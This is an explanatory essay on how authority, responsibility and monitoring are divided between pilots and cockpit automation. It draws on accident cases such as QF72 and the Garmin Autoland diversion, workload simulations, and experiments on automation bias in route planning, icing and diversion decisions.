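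The rule may vary between aircraft of the same type. When Airbus surveyed its A320 and A330 fleets, only slightly more than 30% had the function active. Crews who fly aircraft with and without it must learn two procedures and check the display to see which applies. Without the function, the pilot flying must disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand, so a pilot who expects the autopilot to do it could lose several of the 35 seconds.

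### A limit the pilot cannot pass

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends inputs to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can block inputs that would take the aircraft outside its safe range of speeds and attitudes, a feature called *flight-envelope protection*. On an Airbus in its normal mode, a pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets the most lift the wing can safely give, and the computers prevent a stall. On a Boeing 777, the controls become heavier near the edge of the safe range, but the pilot can still push or pull past it.

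A firm limit is most useful when a frightened pilot pulls too hard to avoid a mountain, and most dangerous when the computers miscalculate where the aircraft is in its envelope. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' report, found that two minutes later the flight control computers responded to false values of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, by pitching the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

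FlightGlobal reported that the pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt to the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. No pilot could have diagnosed the fault and intervened in under two seconds, so a right to override would have done little about the first pitch-down.

The accident resembles the sensor example because the A330 also had three sources to compare. The ATSB noted in its interim report that the other two units were working correctly. The computers' method for filtering out false readings failed for one unusual pattern of repeated spikes, and Airbus redesigned it. Comparing three sensors does not catch every error, and under a limit rule the pilot cannot override the computers when it misses one.

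### When the pilot does not answer

A pilot may be silent because they are concentrating, distracted or unconscious, and the assistant may be unable to tell which. Under the FAA's 2017 guidance, an airline can address the same problem in human crews by directing the monitoring pilot to take over after two unanswered challenges.

The problem is acute in fighter aircraft, because a hard turn can drain blood from the pilot's head and cause a blackout. The US Air Force began fitting an automatic ground-collision avoidance system to its F-16s in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and hands back control. In 2016, it saved a student pilot who had blacked out over Arizona.

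The fighter system waits until the last moment to intervene because military pilots often fly low on purpose, and earlier interventions would keep interrupting them. It does not ask for consent, since an unconscious pilot cannot give it, but a conscious pilot can override the system. A mistaken intervention usually causes an unnecessary climb, which is much less harmful than failing to act when the pilot is unconscious. This makes the override rule easier to justify than it would be for a choice between two sensors, where either answer could be the dangerous one.

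Garmin's Autoland takes over for much longer. It can choose an airport, fly there, make radio calls, land, brake and shut down the engines. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot does not interact with the aircraft for a certain time or if the cabin loses pressure. Garmin introduced it in 2019, and more than 1,700 aircraft now have it, according to King Air Magazine.

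Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, and the pilots were conscious. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), two pilots were flying an otherwise empty King Air out of Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. They put on their oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, chose an airport near Denver and flew there.

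The pilots could have taken back control but decided not to. Chris Townsley, the operator's chief executive, said they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and faced a system that was all-or-nothing. They left it engaged, monitored it and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. As their employer, the operator has an interest in presenting their decision favorably, but the account is consistent with the successful landing. There is also evidence that at least one pilot was conscious, because another pilot in the area heard someone, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency.

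Autoland broadcast "pilot incapacitation" because its designers had built it for a pilot who could not respond. The crew had in fact accepted the system's decision, but it had no way to report that. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio and kept other traffic away. The false message did no harm, but it misled controllers about who was in charge.

### The person who answers for the flight

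Townsley justified the crew's choice by citing 14 CFR 91.3, a US regulation that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the other flight rules in Part 91 as far as the emergency demands, and must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one.

The regulation gives one person both authority and responsibility, and that person remains responsible when automation takes over the work. Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, noted in a talk covered by Aerospace America (2026) that this holds even for a remote pilot. On the King Air, the pilots had delegated the flying, the navigation and most of the radio work, but the pilot in command would still have been responsible for a crash.

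Regulators have shown that responsibility can move with authority. Under the European rule on TCAS advisories, once an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that it is clear of the conflict, and becomes responsible again only after acknowledging that the aircraft is returning to its clearance.

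The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* provides that nothing in the rules relieves the pilot in command of responsibility for taking whatever action will best avert a collision, including manoeuvres based on TCAS advisories. The pilot must normally follow these advisories but remains responsible for the result. This is partly because there is an exception for advisories that would endanger the aircraft, and someone has to judge when it applies.

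### Do pilots take the blame for the machine?

Some critics argue that automation has taken decisions away from pilots and left them with the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this. In her comparison, the human operator absorbs blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Jalaeian and colleagues similarly argue that people too busy to influence an automated system will still be held responsible for what it does.

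The argument is that pilots did not control the decision and that they were blamed for it. The accidents above support these two claims to different degrees.

At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew, not a machine, controlled the decision, but the rule about whom to obey was unclear. James Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, considers the early blame they received unfair because the international rules did not tell pilots which command to follow. The BFU named their descent and the controller's late instruction as immediate causes, but it also blamed the regulations and Skyguide, the company that had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night. Skyguide drew the widest criticism in the final report, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

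The Qantas pilots had no control over the first pitch-down, and the investigators did not blame them for it. The official summary, reproduced in *Qantas Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA flight QF72*, describes their response as "timely and appropriate" and places the fault in how the computers processed the sensor data.

So neither investigation protected the technology by blaming the pilots. But two well-resourced investigations are a small sample, and blame is usually decided elsewhere. German law limits the BFU's purpose to preventing future accidents and explicitly excludes assigning blame or liability. Courts, employers and newspapers can assign blame, so a pilot cleared by investigators could still lose a job or a lawsuit.

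The argument is stronger when limited to decisions the pilot cannot affect. Rules such as 91.3 assign responsibility before a flight, whether or not the pilot will be able to affect a particular decision. No pilot could have met that responsibility during the two seconds in which the A330 pitched down. Rules could shift some of it to the manufacturer or operator, as the European rule shifts it away from the controller. Jalaeian and colleagues instead argue that because people answer for the outcome, designers must let them take full control and leave them enough time to monitor the automation and intervene. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation kept pushing the nose down against its pilots' efforts.

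### The case for a human final say

Accident statistics make pilots look worse than they are because they leave out the failures that pilots resolve. Pritchett pointed out that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, and that pilots usually deal with them without anyone else noticing. In just over half of accidents, pilots cannot resolve a technical failure. But the failures they do resolve are the ones that would matter if designers took the final decision away from pilots.

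People can also weigh facts that nobody built into the software. After the second pitch-down, the Qantas crew judged that more could follow and, with seriously injured people aboard, diverted to the nearby airfield at Learmonth. The computers could not have made that judgement, since they had treated the false readings as real. Pilots still exercise final authority when they agree to let the automation fly, as the King Air pilots did after considering the ice, the mountains and a fault they could not explain.

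Pritchett also complained that most automation cannot recognise when it is reaching its limits and ask for help. As long as that is true, somebody else has to be able to stop it.

The main objection is that a right to override helps little if the pilot does not notice the problem. Pritchett herself said that "human operators are poor monitors", citing the 1951 report by Fitts and colleagues. The radar study also found that pilots often respond weakly even to a loud and explicit command. When a decision must take effect within seconds or match a decision in another aircraft, the evidence favours letting the machine act first and the pilot intervene afterwards.

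The sensor switch falls between these cases. No other aircraft has to coordinate with it, and the pilot may see useful evidence out the window, so a pilot with time to look has good reason to keep the decision. Lower down, among the buildings, the pilot has less time to look and a wrong position matters more. Waiting for the pilot's consent then protects the flight from a faulty recommendation but prolongs its reliance on a faulty GPS. The better rule depends on which fault is more likely.

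## The monitoring that a division of work creates

A pilot with the final say over a sensor can use that authority well only by keeping track of what the assistant is doing. Designers can easily miss this extra task when they divide up the work of flying the aircraft.

### Answering for someone else's work

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods illustrated the problem with an imaginary computer consultant. The user gathers data for the machine, which offers a solution for the user to accept or reject. People who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over both the decision and the responsibility for it. The user of this machine keeps the responsibility but has little influence over how the machine reaches its answer.

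Woods called this a double bind. Some users will reject everything, looking for grounds to call the machine unreliable, while others will accept everything because the consequences of wrongly overruling it would be too serious for them. Neither group judges the individual answer. Users could solve the problem independently and compare the results, but that takes a skill they may lose if the machine normally does the work. Woods quoted an account of chip-design software that laid out a circuit but left five wires unconnected. The engineer who had to finish the job didn't know why the program had chosen that layout and had to rethink the whole problem.

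Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, credit Woods with first identifying the authority–responsibility mismatch. They write that the responsible agent has to get information about the outcome, monitor the agent doing the work, and perhaps intervene. If the assistant switches from GPS to Lidar and the pilot is responsible for the aircraft's position, the pilot has to see the new position, compare it with another source, and be able to change sensors again. A designer who assigns the switching to the assistant also creates these tasks for the pilot, even if nobody writes them down.

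Raunak Bhattacharyya explains why monitoring another agent is demanding. Nobody knows in advance when that agent will fail, so the monitoring has to continue constantly, at least at some level. The monitor needs the same information as the agent doing the work, or something equivalent, and the decision to intervene may be both difficult and urgent. But in *Analysis and Synthesis of Allocations of Authority and Responsibility*, Bhattacharyya (2016) also notes that designers may create a mismatch between authority and responsibility on purpose, because a second agent who checks the first protects against error. Designers therefore have to account for the extra monitoring, though it is sometimes worthwhile.

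Monitoring is worth the effort only if the monitor can do something about a failure. Neogi and colleagues give the example of an eight-rotor electric aircraft whose flight control system fails catastrophically. It is unclear what a pilot could do to recover the aircraft, however quickly the pilot noticed the failure.

### Making the hidden work countable

Designers of a new operation often ask experts how much work it will create. Bhattacharyya argues that experts' experience may not carry over to an operation unlike any they have seen, and that trials with real pilots and controllers come too late for easy changes. Pritchett and colleagues instead developed a simulation platform called Work Models that Compute, which represents the work separately from the people and machines that do it. Designers can then reassign a task from one agent to another without rewriting the model.

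The model consists of resources and actions. A *resource* is a fact about the world, such as the aircraft's airspeed, and an *action* reads some resources and changes others. A pilot flying by hand reads the airspeed and adjusts it directly. If the autopilot controls the airspeed, it does the same every fiftieth of a second, but the pilot has a new action, entering a target speed. *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson's report to NASA on work from 2006 to 2010, models this action as taking two seconds and recurring every minute or after an instruction from air traffic control. The target speed exists only because the pilot and the autopilot share the job. Researchers call the work that the flight itself requires *taskwork* and the work of coordinating it *teamwork*.

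Each action in the simulation has a time when it is next due, an agent that performs it and an agent responsible for it. The simulation keeps the actions in a list ordered by time, runs the first, returns it to the list at its next due time and moves on to the next action. When one agent needs information that another has set, the simulation records that the information must pass between them. In the 2015 study, it also added a monitoring action whenever the performing agent and the responsible agent differed. Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2016), in *Modeling the monitoring inherent within aviation function allocations*, present this as a way to compare many allocations and conditions during design.

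Johnson proposes eight measures for judging an allocation.

| Measure | What the researchers look at |
|---|---|
| Workload | Number and duration of a person's actions, and time spent at the limit |
| Mismatches | Functions that one agent performs and another answers for, and the monitoring they create |
| Coherence | Share of functions that belong entirely to one agent |
| Interruptions | Times the automation breaks into a pilot's checklist or briefing |
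| Boundary conditions | Time the automation spends in conditions it cannot handle properly |
| Adaptation | Whether the pilot can change approach to suit the situation |
| Predictability | Actions that the pilot could not foresee |
| Mission performance | Thrust, time to land, and altitude or speed restrictions broken |

Johnson's team applied them to 360 simulated arrivals with one pilot and four ways of sharing the work with the automation. The most manual version had no mismatches, because the pilot chose every heading, altitude and speed and the autopilot followed them. The next had one, because the automation followed the route's waypoints while the pilot was responsible for them. The third had two, because it also assigned the vertical path to the automation. The most automated version had three, because it also let the automation receive instructions from air traffic control.

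These counts depend on the assumption that a certified autopilot is responsible for its own control of heading, airspeed and vertical speed. Under a rule such as 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is also responsible for these three functions, so each count would rise by three. The simulated pilot monitored them anyway, so the assumption mainly affects which monitoring the researchers attributed to mismatches.

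The most automated version gave the pilot slightly fewer actions than the most manual one, but the time spent on those actions may not have differed significantly. Monitoring replaced much of the work that the automation took over. Pritchett argues more generally in *Modelling the Work of the Flightdeck* that adding a team member increases the total amount of work, even if each member has less to do.

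The researchers also limited how many tasks the pilot could handle at once, to three, seven or 50 according to Pritchett, with 50 amounting to no limit. When the pilot reached a limit, some work went undone, including monitoring that the mismatches had created. This happened partly because the researchers gave monitoring a lower priority than other work, so it does not prove that real pilots behave this way. But it does show a weakness in allocations that rely on monitoring, because the protection is lost when the pilot is busiest.

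No version did best on every measure. The automation interrupted the pilot about once per flight in the two more manual versions and about once every five flights in the two more automated ones. When air traffic control ordered the descent late, the more automated versions spent over 40% longer well away from the planned vertical path, because the automation limited its rate of descent and the pilot had not reprogrammed it. An unexpected tailwind reversed this ranking, because the automation adjusted continuously and the pilot only occasionally. The manual version did best on mismatches despite its weakness in a tailwind, so a design choice based on mismatches alone would have overlooked that weakness.

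### Three aircraft and a controller

Ijtsma and colleagues used the same platform to study the division of work between aircraft and the ground. In their simulation, three aircraft, one from the west and two from the east, merge to land on a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The leading aircraft follow an efficient continuous descent, and the second aircraft from the east adjusts its speed to stay 60 seconds behind the one in front. In some runs, the western aircraft asks to land first, as a medical flight might, and the other two must manoeuvre behind it.

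Three flight crews and one air traffic controller share eight blocks of work. The researchers defined five ways of dividing these blocks, ranging from the controller doing everything to the crews doing everything.

| Block of work | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the vertical path | Ground | Air | Air | Air | Air |
| Managing the aircraft's configuration, such as its flaps | Ground | Air | Air | Air | Air |
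| Controlling direction | Ground | Air | Air | Air | Air |
| Controlling speed | Ground | Ground | Air | Air | Air |
| Managing the lateral route | Ground | Ground | Ground | Air | Air |
| Managing the vertical profile | Ground | Ground | Ground | Ground | Air |
| Managing the speed plan | Ground | Ground | Ground | Ground | Air |
| Handling abnormal situations | Ground | Ground | Ground | Ground | Air |

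They used the same five patterns for authority and for responsibility and tried every combination, which gave 25 complete allocations. Each block where an allocation's authority and responsibility columns differ is a mismatch. If authority follows pattern 3 and responsibility follows pattern 2, the columns agree on seven blocks and differ only on speed control, which the crews carry out but the controller is responsible for. The controller therefore has to monitor the crews' speed control. If the patterns are swapped, the same block is mismatched, but the crews have to monitor the controller.

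Five of the 25 combinations have no mismatches because both columns are the same. The other 20 have between one and eight. The extreme case pairs authority 5 with responsibility 1, so the crews do everything and the controller is responsible for all of it.

The number of mismatched blocks is a poor guide to when monitoring will be needed. Some actions in an arrival happen once per aircraft, such as starting the descent, while a calculation of the speed needed to keep the right spacing may repeat every second. With authority 3 and responsibility 2, the single mismatch produced three bursts of heavy monitoring for the controller, starting about 100, 180 and 480 seconds into the simulation. An average over the whole arrival would have hidden these bursts, the third of which began just as one of the controller's busiest periods ended.

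Giving the crews more authority increased their own tasks and reduced the controller's. But when Ijtsma and colleagues included monitoring, they found that responsibility affected an agent's total load more than authority did. The table shows part of the reason. A controller who is responsible for all eight blocks has to perform or monitor each one, so handing a block to the crews means monitoring it instead of performing it.

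Neither the table nor the rest of the paper explains why responsibility should matter more than authority. A controller who performs all eight blocks is busy with all eight, whoever is responsible for them. If every action creates exactly one monitoring action, as the paper describes, swapping the authority and responsibility patterns should leave each agent with the same total. A more cautious reading is that responsibility can create as much work as authority, and that designers who count only the tasks they hand over will underestimate the load on whoever remains responsible.

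The agents also had to exchange more information when the crews and the controller had similar shares of the work, because their actions depended on each other more often. Monitoring required further exchanges wherever there were mismatches. Bhattacharyya points out that designers may want less exchange, to make communication efficient, or more, to give agents a chance to catch each other's errors. The thesis therefore treats the allocation as a network problem, in which each action is a point and the lines between points represent the information that actions share. A computer divides the points into an air group and a ground group to minimise or maximise the information passing between them, within limits on each group's workload.

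The simulated crews and controller in the Schiphol study acted immediately, made no mistakes and monitored every action the instant it happened. Ijtsma and colleagues designed them this way so that any problem would come from the division of work rather than from training or ability. The results therefore show how much monitoring each allocation requires, but not how much of it real people would manage.

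Like the methods for allocating tasks, the simulation cannot find a task that everyone has overlooked. A modeller who included "switch to Lidar" but forgot "test the Lidar" would get a monitoring action for the switch and none for the test.

### The drone with the failing battery

Pritchett's group at Penn State later studied whether monitoring would catch a fault, using a simulated day of cookie deliveries by small drones that Neogi and colleagues summarise. Five electric drones flew 30 missions, 60 flights in all, under remote operators who could not see them. One drone had a degraded battery and, if nobody noticed, would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight.

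As in the earlier studies, the simulation generated monitoring wherever authority and responsibility differed. The researchers compared basic, full and extended monitoring, and varied how the team shared information and when the monitoring took place. They measured how often each form could detect the bad battery and how often it would raise a false alarm. No form was perfect, and accuracy varied significantly with who had which information and when the monitoring took place. All forms added to the agents' workload and to the information they had to exchange.

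The NASA summary gives no detection rates, so it does not show which form was best or by how much. According to the summary, more monitoring was not a complete answer because an agent with too much to do delayed its monitoring until it was too late to matter. Some actions have to happen at a particular moment, such as checking the drone's battery before take-off.

Accuracy also depended on the standard used to judge the battery. The operator could compare it with an operational objective, for example by checking whether the drone has enough charge for its next flight, or with an idealised model of the process, for example by checking whether the battery is draining faster than a healthy one would. Using the model could reveal the fault earlier, but cold weather or a headwind might also make a healthy battery look faulty.

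The same choice arises with the position sensors. A pilot can check whether the aircraft is safely clear of the buildings or whether GPS still agrees with the other sensors. GPS can already be drifting while the aircraft is well clear of the buildings, so a pilot who checks only the clearance may learn of the problem late.

### Are people poor monitors?

This matters more if people are bad at monitoring. Pritchett cited the 1951 report by Fitts and colleagues in 2026 when she called people poor monitors. Neogi and colleagues object to this usual reading, pointing out that the report makes the narrower claim that people are poor *passive* monitors.

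If people cannot monitor well because of how the human mind works, better displays and training will not help much, and designers should avoid giving them the job. If people monitor badly because their tools and tasks do not suit them, designers can improve monitoring by changing those tools and tasks. Neogi and colleagues want researchers to separate these two causes before using poor monitoring to justify a particular division of work.

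Pritchett's explanation is closer to the narrower claim than her slogan suggests. "It is hard to just sit and stare at this thing," she said, according to Aerospace America. She was describing a supervisor who waits for a rare failure, often without being able to see everything the automation is doing, and then has to take over using skills that have faded. Fitts and colleagues raised doubts about the same situation.

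Airline pilots are often in a similar position. Pritchett estimated in a 2017 talk, covered in Volpe's *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017), that a pilot flies by hand for only two to seven minutes of an average flight. The rest of the time, pilots watch the instruments, but they also look outside, talk to controllers and deal with their airline. Pritchett worried that more powerful automation moves them further from the work of flying, while they are still expected to recognise when to step in.

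Flight records show that pilots often step in successfully. Neogi and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which a US government and industry working group examined major incidents where pilots had prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. Without a procedure to follow, the pilots must have understood what was happening well enough to work out a response.

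This is weaker evidence about monitoring than it appears. The study selected incidents that ended well, so it cannot show how often pilots miss something. Regulations also generally require aircraft to alert the crew to dangerous failures, and a pilot who responds to an alarm was not necessarily monitoring. The same caution applies to Pritchett's point that pilots routinely resolve malfunctions. To settle the argument, researchers would need to know how often pilots notice problems without an alarm.

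*A Model of Monitoring as Sensemaking* gives a plausible account of active monitoring. It proposes that expert pilots keep a picture of the situation in mind, ask a question about it and work out where to find the evidence, rather than just moving their eyes around the instruments in a set pattern. The model is meant as a basis for training, and it suggests why "watch the GPS" is a poor instruction, since it gives the pilot nothing in particular to find out. A pilot who asks "Does the map put us on the correct side of the river?" and looks for the answer will notice if it is wrong.

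Airlines' crew resource management makes monitoring an explicit requirement, according to Neogi and colleagues, because pilots under time pressure might otherwise delay or omit it. They suggest that new kinds of operation may need something similar. Pritchett would shift some of the monitoring to automation, which would handle routine radio calls and broad checks of the aircraft's systems while pilots keep practising their flying.

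For the sensor assistant, these ideas suggest that software should compare the three positions continuously, and that at a set point the pilot should answer a specific question, such as whether the proposed Lidar position matches a landmark. The pilot would need time for that check before the aircraft is among the buildings. If the check comes during a busy part of the descent, the pilot may well skip it, and on most flights nothing will happen to show that it was missed.

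## How the form of advice affects whether pilots check it

A pilot's approval of a sensor change protects the flight only if the pilot has looked at something besides the assistant's request. Experiments with pilots suggest that whether they do so depends partly on how a computer presents its advice.

Many airlines train pilots to make decisions in a fixed order called FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. Pilots pause to reflect before the decision. An assistant can help with any of the first three steps. The table shows four forms of help for a pilot whose GPS has started to drift.

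| Form of support | What the assistant shows | What the pilot does before deciding | What the pilot may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the state | All three positions on a map | Works out what is wrong and what to do | A good option, if time is short |
| Evaluating the pilot's plan | How well the sensor the pilot has picked agrees with the others | Thinks of a plan | Better plans the pilot never tried |
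| Listing options | Every sensor, with its likely error | Compares the entries | Anything the list leaves out |
| Recommending one action | "Switch to Lidar" | Accepts or rejects it | Alternatives, and reasons against the advice |

A pilot who receives a recommendation starts from an answer and looks for reasons to reject it. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) call this *backward reasoning* in *Beyond Recommendations*. In *forward reasoning*, the pilot works from the facts to an answer, which the computer's answer may then support or contradict.

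### Missed events and wrongly followed advice

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied *automation bias*, the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing evidence. This habit can lead a pilot to make what they called an omission error, missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, or a commission error, following an automated instruction that other instruments contradict. *Complacency* is a related term for checking automation too seldom because it has usually been right.

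A second person may not catch such errors. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person teams of students were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not flagged and to follow a wrong instruction. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) found that the bias persisted in professional crews. After a false engine-fire warning, some pilots remembered confirming signs that had never appeared, so a pilot's own account of having checked is weak evidence.

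A pilot who relies on the assistant for a cue has not cross-checked that cue, just as two people who rely on the same display have not cross-checked the display.

### Planning a route around storms

In the early 1990s Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights around bad weather, with ten pilots using each of three versions of a computer tool. In the simplest version, the pilot sketched a route on a map and the computer evaluated it by working out the altitudes, fuel and arrival time. The middle version also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain, then ask for the shortest route within them. The most automatic version displayed a recommended route as soon as the case began.

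On a flight east from Portland, all 30 pilots went north of a line of thunderstorms. Eighteen of the 20 who could get a route from the computer took the one it suggested, but only two of the ten who had to sketch their own chose the same route. Six of the sketchers stayed farther from the storm. To draw the route one leg at a time, they had to zoom in on the point where the shorter path turned south, and they saw how close it came to the forecast storm. Several then considered that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the whole route on a national map, where it seemed fine.

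Both northern routes were acceptable, so the form of support had changed what the pilots examined without causing an error. In a later case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer made a poor suggestion. It treated the weather forecast as certain and, with its strictest limits, chose an eastern route between two severe storms that could have grown together. One of the ten sketchers chose a similar route, as did three pilots with the middle version and four with the automatic one.

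Four of ten pilots accepted a poor plan with one design, compared with one of ten with the other. Smith and colleagues summarised this as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept the plan, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

Pilots with the automatic version generally considered alternatives to its suggestion. Nine of the ten worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the ten sketchers. Several of them drew a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's eastern route without considering how the storms beside it might develop. At least one said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Smith and colleagues had considered "overreliance" a shallow label for the Portland case too, because it does not explain what the design led pilots to look at.

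Some pilots held the alternative to a stricter standard than the assistant's recommendation, so a record showing that a pilot examined an alternative does not prove that the pilot checked the recommendation.

Having pilots plan their own routes protected some of them from a bad suggestion, but it also meant that others missed a good one. In the case where the suggestion was good, winds made it quicker to pass north of a storm, although the southern part of the storm looked smaller. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with computer-generated routes went north. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots who sketched routes had not looked at the winds.

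Designers cannot foresee every situation a tool will meet. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes keeping a person "in the loop" as the typical safeguard. The San Antonio case shows a weakness in this safeguard. The pilot needs to notice what the computer has left out, but the computer's suggestion can draw the pilot's attention elsewhere.

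### Telling the pilot where the ice is, or what to do about it

A pilot replanning a route has minutes to compare plans, but ice on an aircraft can require a response within seconds. The correct response depends on where the ice is. If ice makes the wing stall, the pilot should lower the nose, but doing so can make matters worse if the tailplane has stalled instead.

Sarter and Schroeder's *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* compared two ways of helping pilots deal with icing. Nine pilots had a *status display* showing where the ice was, nine had a *command display* showing what to do, and nine had no aid. According to *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with none. The aids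 were right 70% of the time.

In Sarter and Schroeder's study of icing, the stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% when an aid gave accurate information and 89% when it gave inaccurate information. These figures combine the two displays, but they found that inaccurate information was especially harmful when it was given as a command and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

Anyone deciding whether to install such an aid needs to combine these rates. At 70% reliability, the expected stall rate is

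0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89% ≈ 39%

which is worse than the 30% for pilots with no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even. Even that may be too low a target, because the calculation assumes that pilots respond to wrong advice in the same way however reliable the aid is. Pilots who had learned to trust a better aid might follow its rare errors more readily.

The pilots also had little to check the aid against. Bragg and colleagues report a survey of 386 regional airline pilots in which 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but pilots cannot see the tailplane. A status display at least leaves the pilot to choose the response, which gives one more chance to notice that the aircraft's behavior does not match the display.

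Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues think a command may be better when the pilot must respond at once, as in a stall, even if it is sometimes wrong, and a status display better when there is more time or a wrong action would be very harmful. TCAS advisories also require an immediate response. But in a stall, the case Bragg and colleagues tested, the pilot must respond at once and a wrong response would be very harmful, so their advice supports both kinds of display.

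How a display shows the state also affects pilots' decisions. *Pilot information requirements for improved in-flight icing decisions* describes a web-based experiment with 230 pilots in which every graphical display of icing led to better routing decisions than the existing text reports.

### Choosing an airport

Zhang and colleagues compared forms of support for diversions, in which a flight has to land somewhere other than planned. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, 30 of them first officers. Each flew three scenarios alone in a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320, using one of four versions of a tablet tool.

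In the scenario designed to show whether pilots checked the tool's advice, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tool favoured Hanover, a usual alternative with good ground connections. But every other flight bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and the tool did not account for traffic. The researchers had told all the pilots that the tool ignored anything outside its table of airports.

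| Version of the tool | What the pilot saw | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Nearby airports with weather, runways, time and fuel | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | The same list, ranked, with up to three airports marked | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | Possible problems highlighted throughout the flight, with no ranking | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
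| Hints, then recommendations | Hints in normal flight, recommendations in the emergency | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Only the difference between the list and the recommendations was statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.02). The estimated sixfold increase is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a slight decrease to a 39-fold increase.

The last column shows that two pilots with the plain list avoided Hanover for reasons other than traffic, such as Berlin being closer. The list therefore seems to be better at preventing the error than at prompting pilots to think of traffic. Even so, only two pilots with recommendations rejected Hanover because of traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to think for themselves.

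Half the pilots who had the hints made the same error, even though the hints didn't recommend any option. The tool had marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots knew the runways were usable but found the colour hard to ignore, and one said it made him look at Hanover. A display of the aircraft's situation can therefore steer a pilot much as a recommendation would, if its colours make one option look better than the rest.

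Pilots can follow a recommendation without being biased by it. In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the tool favoured Casablanca. Four pilots in an earlier discussion had said they would go to Faro or back to Tenerife, so the researchers expected resistance. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had only the list. Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Without the group with only the list, the researchers might have mistaken a sensible decision for deference to the computer.

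After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided roughly 85 to 120 seconds sooner on average than pilots with the list. In the medical emergency, recommendations alone gave no clear time advantage over the list, because pilots stopped to verify them. Pilots who had received hints first decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.07). Many of them had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, and the recommendation confirmed their plan.

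In the route-planning, icing and diversion experiments, which span about three decades, more pilots made poor decisions when a computer gave them a wrong recommendation than when they had no recommendation. The groups had only eight to ten members, though. None of the experiments tested a language model, and the "AI" in the diversion tool was a hand-tuned scoring formula. An assistant that can discuss its advice might help a pilot find flaws in it, or might make bad advice more persuasive.

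### When the pilot's errors follow the assistant's

A second opinion is valuable because two independent judges seldom make the same mistake at once. Suppose an assistant judges whether a replacement sensor is fit to use and is wrong in 5% of cases. A pilot judging independently is wrong in 10%. If they disagree, they investigate and find the right answer. An error gets through only when both are wrong:

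0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

That is 5 in every 1,000 decisions. The drawback is having to investigate 140 disagreements, 45 in which only the assistant is wrong and 95 in which only the pilot is.

Now suppose that the pilot accepts the assistant's answer unchecked in 60% of cases and judges independently in the other 40%. The chance that the pilot goes along with a wrong answer is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.64, so errors get through at a rate of

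0.05 × 0.64 = 0.032

or 32 in every 1,000. The assistant is no less accurate and the pilot no less skilled, but more than six times as many errors reach the aircraft. The correlation between their errors has risen from zero to about 0.5. If the pilot accepted every answer, 50 errors would get through, exactly as many as if there were no pilot.

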